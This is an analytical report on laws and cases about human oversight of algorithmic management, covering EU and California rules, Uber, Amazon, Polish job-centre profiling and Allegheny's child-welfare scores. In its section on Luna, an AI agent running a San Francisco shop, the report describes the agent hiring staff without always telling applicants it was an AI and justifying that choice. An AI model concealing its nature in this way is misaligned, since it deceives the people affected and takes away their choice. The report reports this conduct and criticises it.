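EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

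Simet and Bacciarelli found that, the day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they act (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

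The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country writes it into its own law. A courier in Berlin still has her rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, including Article 22 on fully automated decisions, but she generally cannot enforce the new deadlines for a platform to explain and review its decisions. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, but that process takes years. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in writing a directive protecting whistle-blowers into law.

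### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California took a narrower approach. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts that the legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it would have required employers to send notices about even the most innocuous tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed its successor, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

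The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the human cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

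The employer must then give the employee a separate notice, in plain language, that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must name someone she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used, and the employer may not retaliate against her for asking.

Whatever an employer is deciding, it may not use these systems to break labour, safety or civil rights laws, to infer protected characteristics such as race or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

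SB 947 does not define "primarily", so an employer could claim that the software was only one factor among many. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The word "corroborate" is a bigger weakness. The human may use personnel files, interviews or the employee's work to corroborate the output, but may also use the data that produced it. California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the June version would have required the reviewer to investigate independently. Under the final version, a supervisor who receives a warning about low productivity could open the scanner log behind it, see that the number is right and confirm the warning.

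Legislators made other concessions before the bill passed, as the marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They removed workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed the rule on deactivating accounts, so platform drivers who are lawfully classified as independent contractors get no protection.

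| | EU Platform Work Directive | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Platform workers, including many who are self-employed | Employees |
| Decisions needing a human | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract, or anything equally harmful | Discipline and dismissal |
| What the human must do | Take the decision | Corroborate it, if the employer relied primarily on software |
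| What the worker receives | Written reasons by the day it takes effect | Notice that software was used and, on request, a description of her data |
| Review afterwards | A reasoned reply within two weeks | A person to contact, but no right to a second review |
| Penalties | For breaches of the main rules on algorithms, up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500 per violation; a court can add punitive damages |

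California's privacy agency defines human involvement more strictly. Under regulations that larger businesses must follow from January 2027, a person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. If nobody qualifies, the business must notify people before using the software for important decisions about their work. SB 947 expressly leaves such regulations in force. Training reviewers to the agency's standard would help an employer comply with both sets of rules.

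### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Requiring a human decision achieves little if the human just accepts what the software has flagged. Several Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal went to court after the company deactivated them over suspected fraud. They sued in the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The drivers said that software had dismissed them, while Uber said that specialists in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case and made the decision.

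A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that human involvement in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers before deciding. In a related ruling the same day, the court held that drivers were entitled to know more about how Uber's software matched them with passengers and set their fares.

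The 2023 judgment is useful because the court asked whether a person had been involved and also wanted evidence that this person could have reached a different conclusion. A driver may have an innocent explanation for a strange-looking trip, such as a passenger who changed the destination twice, but a reviewer who sees only the software's data cannot learn of it.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating accounts over suspected fraud and low customer ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land reports that the breaches took place between 2018 and 2022, and that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine is the second-largest yet under the General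 Data Protection Regulation.

A penalty of that size gives other platforms a strong reason to hire reviewers. But the case began in 2020, when a human rights group complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The decision came six years later, much too late for a driver who needed to work the following week, and the fine does not replace anyone's lost income.

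### Amazon's letter and its reply

In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, about a man dismissed from a warehouse in Baltimore. The letter described a system that tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Accompanying documents showed that the warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year.

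The technology news site The Verge published the letter in 2019. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees. It said it coached people who fell behind before dismissing them, and that supervisors could override the process.

Both statements could be accurate if the system generated a dismissal and a supervisor could cancel it. Amazon also had different reasons to emphasise the automatic system and the supervisor's role. The man had complained that Amazon dismissed him for legally protected activity, so an automatic process helped to show that no manager had singled him out. Pointing to the managers helped when the public objected to machines firing people.

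The published documents do not settle which account better describes the warehouse. That depends on how often supervisors cancelled a dismissal and what happened to the supervisors who did. A supervisor whose own performance figures suffer when she excuses a slow worker is in much the same position as a naviHealth case manager with a target to meet.

SB 947 would probably require some human involvement in such dismissals, but it might change little. Suppose the software recommends dismissing a woman who packed 80 items an hour when the target was 100. Her supervisor could corroborate the number in the log and confirm the recommendation in a minute. He might still comply with the law without finding out whether her scanner kept failing or she spent the week packing heavier goods than her colleagues. If he asked her and learned of either problem, he would have grounds to reject the recommendation,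 because the law also covers output that is "incomplete" or "misleading".

The standard penalty gives a large employer little reason to prefer the first supervisor. If the employer dismissed 300 people without corroboration, and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $150,000. Punitive damages may worry it more, although only the state or a public prosecutor can bring the case.

### The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act

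SB 947's rules on corroboration and notice apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker. A target of 100 items an hour may harm a worker more than the way her employer enforces it, but SB 947's other bans would affect the target only if it broke another law. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses pressure and safety, but it does not cover a warehouse with ordinary employees because the warehouse is not a platform. An EU warehouse worker therefore depends mostly on general employment and safety law, data protection law and the AI Act, whose main duties for workplace systems will not apply until December 2027.

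Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The AI Act also leaves out software that does not meet its definition of AI, such as a spreadsheet that an employer uses to set a punishing quota.

The European Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act that includes a chapter on algorithmic management. It opened the second phase of consultation on the plan in July 2026. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. After that, the European Parliament and national governments could still amend or reject it, so workers cannot rely on it yet.

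Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to cover all sectors and technologies. Employers would have to assess a system's risks to health, equality and workers' autonomy before introducing it and throughout its use, and suspend it if it proved harmful. Workers would have a right to independent human review. Employers would also remain responsible when an outside company supplied the software, so a shop could not blame its scheduling vendor for an unlawful rota.

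They also argue that consultation is too weak if an employer tells staff about a system only shortly before installing it, and that unions should be able to bargain over whether to introduce it and how it works. In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers improved their job quality and preserved the gains in productivity. This gives some reason to doubt that bargaining would slow useful changes, as employers may fear.

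Three firms are too few to show that consultation would work as well elsewhere. German law already gives employee-elected works councils a say over technology that can monitor staff, so these firms may have been used to negotiating about it. The experiment tested consultation, so it offers less support for the stronger bargaining rights that Aloisi and De Stefano favour. Still, workers often know things that the designers of a target do not, such as which shelves take longest to reach, so an employer who asks them before setting the target can avoid many unfair warnings.

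### Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop

In most of these cases, software manages one part of someone's job. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents fail, gave an agent an entire shop to run, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

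Luna chose the shop's name, Andon Market, and its look, stock, prices and opening hours. It oversees the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The shop has made sales but no profit. Luna once ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

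Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might confuse people and put off good candidates.

That explanation is a good argument for a duty to disclose. If some applicants would decline to work for an AI, not telling them takes that choice away. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act now imposes such a duty on developers. SB 947 would not have required anyone to tell the applicants, because its notice rule covers only discipline and dismissal.

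One of the people Luna hired arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Over several months, Luna gave the worker increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action over the contract. Andon Labs eventually stepped in, told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and asked it to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

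Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. That may be true, but the worker's experience also depended on what Luna happened to remember. Staff can adapt more easily to a strict or lenient manager than to one who forgets a rule for months and then applies it.

Luna played a smaller part in the firing than headlines about an AI firing a human suggest. The company noticed the worker's lateness, directed Luna to the relevant policy and asked a question that invited a negative answer. Luna's recommendation was therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, and its human reviewers were partly checking their own suspicion. They probably reached a reasonable result, since anyone could confirm the 17 late arrivals from the shift records. In a case that depended on someone's attitude or the quality of their work, prompting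 the AI and then citing its answer could make a manager's hunch look like an objective finding.

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs everyone at the shop. It guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Petersson added that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. This arrangement keeps tracing simple, because a worker who believes her dismissal was unfair knows which company to hold responsible, and that company had the power to stop it. Andon Labs also has an unusual amount of time to supervise one shop. A chain that installed the same agent in 500 branches to save on managers would have a strong incentive to review its recommendations more quickly.

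### What workers might accept from a manager's AI clone

Another kind of AI manager, the manager clone agent, imitates a particular manager. It is trained on that person's messages and past decisions, and may copy their voice and appearance. It can attend meetings, answer questions or make decisions on the manager's behalf. In six two-hour workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 13 managers and 10 workers made up stories about workplaces where such clones were common, then discussed them.

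The participants could imagine a clone doing useful work, such as standing in at meetings, passing on information, doing routine tasks and making a manager's guidance more widely available. Both groups worried about who would be accountable for what it did and whether it would make them replaceable. They also expected to have less informal contact with each other and to find it harder to tell whether a message really came from the person whose name was on it.

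They did not reject clones outright, but they wanted clear limits on what a clone could do, and for trust to develop gradually within those limits. They also wanted employers to prioritise workers' views and preserve direct communication between people. A company could start by letting a clone summarise a meeting or explain an existing policy, while reserving new assignments, appraisals and discipline for the manager.

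Hardly any of the workshop participants could have worked under such a system, so their responses reflect hopes and fears rather than experience. Managers and workers also attended the same sessions, which may have made some workers less willing to say they would refuse to take any orders from a clone.

Users of an AI agent at a large technology company similarly thought it should earn its independence gradually, instead of having all its powers from the first day. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at the company, where more than 20 teams had used the agent over five months. The agent joined team chats, scheduled meetings, filed bug reports and sometimes acted without being asked.

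Those employees had signed a consent form before the agent joined their team. They could hide a message from it with a tag or remove it from the chat. A clone that speaks for someone's boss is harder to ignore. If it tells a worker to drop one project and start another, she has to guess whether her manager has considered the change, and ignoring a real instruction could harm her more than obeying a mistaken one. An employer could remove this uncertainty by treating a clone's instructions as advice until the manager confirms them.

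## How have welfare and child protection offices used scores that bind their staff?

Public caseworkers often use scores that they are formally free to reject. A job centre clerk in Poland could change the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person if she wrote down her reasons. A hotline worker in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could decline to investigate a family the computer rated as high-risk, but only if a supervisor agreed. The Allegheny staff seem to have overridden the computer far more often than the Polish clerks, even though their rule was stricter.

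### How Poland sorted its unemployed

Poland's job centres began profiling people in May 2014. Places on training, work and similar programmes had been scarce, going to fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people in 2011, and clerks had wide discretion over who received one. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Labour wanted clerks across the country to choose in the same way.

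The software answered eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions from registration records, including the person's age, sex and education. The clerk asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the closest answer from a list. The software scored each answer from 0 to 8 points and added the points into two totals, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to enter it. The totals put the person in one of three profiles, and the law fixed the help available in each. The shares below come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

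| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Mainly job placement, with training or start-up money in justified cases | 2% |
| II | People who needed support | Almost every programme, with penalties for not cooperating | 65% |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special schemes that job centres seldom ran | 33% |

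Officials set the boundaries between profiles to produce target shares, not on the basis of research into what people needed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that officials had tuned the formula to put 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. In 2015, the ministry quietly changed the targets to 70 percent and 15 percent, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, add that the data were unreliable and the formula reflected assumptions officials had made in advance.

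A clerk could correct one person's profile but had no say over the ministry's targets for how many people should be in each category. The system also fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control, because a person's category depended partly on those targets.

### Why clerks rarely changed a profile

Early statistics suggested that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a rate below 4 percent. Neither figure is conclusive, because nobody had complete data, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal noted in its judgment on profiling (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). The Tribunal cited a survey of 35 job centres by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Some centres changed profiles fairly often,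 while others almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing.

These figures also leave out an informal kind of override. The clerk decided which listed answer best matched what the person had said, so she could get a different profile by picking a different answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that clerks sometimes did this. They avoided writing a justification, but they also hid their disagreement from the ministry, which could have used it to find faults in the formula.

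Clerks had to enter detailed reasons if they changed the computer's profile, but not if they accepted it. That burden made the profile a directive, although the ministry called the questionnaire an aid. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The average job centre employee had 95 clients in 2014, according to the OECD.

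Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, puts more of the blame on training, arguing that the authorities did too little to tell clerks that the tool was meant to help them assess people, not to replace their judgment. Some clerks said they could not help a client because the profile ruled it out, even though they had assigned the profile themselves and could change it. Job centres also earned bonuses for getting people into work, which gave staff a reason to concentrate on clients who were easy to place. A clerk who moved someone from profile III to profile II might therefore have added a difficult case to the centre's figures.

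### What unemployed people could contest

The law gave people no separate appeal against their profile, though they could ask the job centre to profile them again. If they refused profiling altogether, they lost their unemployed status and the free health insurance that came with it. They could appeal against that loss, first to the provincial governor and then to a court. Parliament's speaker told the Tribunal that such an appeal would include a check on how the clerk had done the profiling, but it was a poor remedy because people had to lose their status before they could use it.

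The ministry kept the questions and scoring secret, arguing that people would learn which answers to give. Panoptykon went to court, won in 2016 and published them. The ministry's fear was partly justified. Flaszyńska writes that some people who wanted only the health insurance gave answers that would put them in profile III, so that the job centre would leave them alone. But secrecy also kept everyone else from finding out why they could not get on a training course.

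In June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister decide which personal data profiling would use, because parliament should have specified the data in the law itself. The Tribunal also held that the lack of a separate appeal was constitutional, so the judgment led to the end of profiling without giving people a right to challenge a profile.

In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 80 percent wanted the rules changed and 45 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better. The national audit office also found that some unemployed people did not understand the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile.

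Flaszyńska reports that Parliament abolished profiling from 15 June 2019. Job centres kept a revised version of the questionnaire, but staff no longer have to use it or calculate a score, and they can offer anyone any kind of help the law provides. In January 2020, Flaszyńska asked all 340 centres whether they could still identify people who were far from the labour market, and all 317 that replied said they could. One had replaced the profiles with its own letters, from A for the old profile I to D for the old profile III.

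The centres were judging their own work, so their answers do not prove that they now help the right people. But the letters show that a directive may need to change very little to become advice. A clerk could keep classifying people in much the same way because the classification no longer decided what she could offer them.

### How a call about a child becomes a score

Allegheny County's child abuse hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county must investigate some, including reports of bodily injury or sexual abuse. For most others, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to the family. An unnecessary visit heavily burdens the family, but a child can die if no one visits.

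The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help with these decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how its first version worked:

1. The software gathers county records on the children and adults linked to the call, including past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services.
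2. One model estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home, and another how likely it is that someone will call about the child again.
3. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score for any child on either model.
4. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

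A call about two siblings with placement scores of 6 and 18 would therefore get the label, but a call that scored 20 only for the chance of another call would not.

The label is a directive because staff needed permission to override it. They still investigated only 66 percent of the calls that carried it between August 2016 and December 2017. For the rest, a worker thought an investigation was unnecessary and, if staff followed the rules, a supervisor agreed.

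### What staff did when the score was wrong

During those months, a technical fault sometimes caused the software to show staff the wrong score. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, for example for a family's past contact with services. Most of the resulting score errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch.

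Call workers often corrected for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, but about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. That suggests the call workers had noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

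Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated calls that wrongly carried the mandatory label less often than all calls that carried it (57 percent compared with 66 percent), but more than half of the wrongly labelled families still got a visit. Below the highest scores, staff showed no clear sign of noticing that a score was too high.

"Wrong" here means only that the software miscalculated the model's score. A correctly calculated score could also be wrong about a family, and the study could not measure how often staff caught that kind of error. Overriding a correctly calculated score was not always a mistake either, because a worker might know that another investigation had just finished or that the caller's account was implausible. The study still gives better evidence than most laboratory experiments that people can catch a machine's errors, because trained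 staff were deciding about real children and did not know anyone was testing them.

### Race, poverty and the county's defence

The county justifies the tool by arguing that a call worker cannot systematically use hundreds of pieces of data about each family. Early results give this some support. Staff investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after the launch, but they selected them differently. The share of investigations in which social workers found no reason to offer services fell from 63 to 56 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the tool may have contributed.

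Virginia Eubanks made the best-known case against the tool in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). Families who use public services leave records with the county, while richer families who pay for private therapy or drug treatment do not. Asking for help can therefore raise a family's risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among calls that met the mandatory threshold, staff were about equally likely to investigate families from rich and poor neighbourhoods. That finding concerns how staff responded to high scores, so it does not answer Eubanks's objection that poor families are more likely to get them.

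De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of Black children whose calls led to an investigation fell slightly after the launch, while the share of white children rose slightly. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions and calculated that the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percent if the county had simply followed the scores. With staff making the decisions, it was 9 percent. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits.

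The county objected that this comparison was hypothetical, since it had never let the tool decide alone. The county is right, but this does not weaken the finding about staff. If their overrides keep the gap down, the county has a strong reason not to make overriding harder.

Families have little power to correct a score themselves. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that neither they nor their lawyers could find out what score the tool had given them. A parent can therefore dispute an investigator's account of her home but not an error in the score, such as an old allegation counted against the wrong adult.

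### Why the hotline staff departed from the score more often

The override rates from the two countries are not directly comparable. Poland's cover every profile, including many that nobody would have disputed, while the American figure covers only the calls with the highest scores. Overrides also had different consequences. The county could investigate fewer than half of its calls, so a worker who rejected a mandatory label spared her colleagues a visit, whereas a Polish clerk who moved someone into profile II added to the demand for scarce places. But the gap between a third and less than 4 percent is wide enough to suggest that working conditions mattered too.

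*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. All four help to explain the contrast.

The hotline workers had information independent of the score. They heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. When the fault turned a family's history into zeros, the county's database still had the correct history. Polish clerks met the person they were assessing, but they had to spend much of the interview fitting the person's answers into the questionnaire.

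De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that hotline staff had time to look at the records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because Polish clerks had also chosen people's support without a score before 2014. They had less opportunity to use that experience because their caseloads were heavy and the law tied each profile to a fixed list of programmes.

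Managers also became involved at different points. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to approve an override before it took effect, and so shared responsibility for it. A Polish clerk needed no approval, but she had to defend her decision alone if someone questioned it months later. Requiring permission usually makes refusal harder, as it did for Melissa Beebe at UC Davis, but a supervisor who is available and often agrees may make refusal safer. Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny's hotline staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and found that pressure from the organisation still affected how much they relied on the tool.

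In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that people can generally provide the oversight such policies promise. Allegheny's results do not refute this, because they show only that some people could do so under favourable conditions, which may not last. The staff in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had mostly learned the job without a score, while newer workers learn it with one. The county could plant errors in the scores to check whether newer workers are as good at noticing them.
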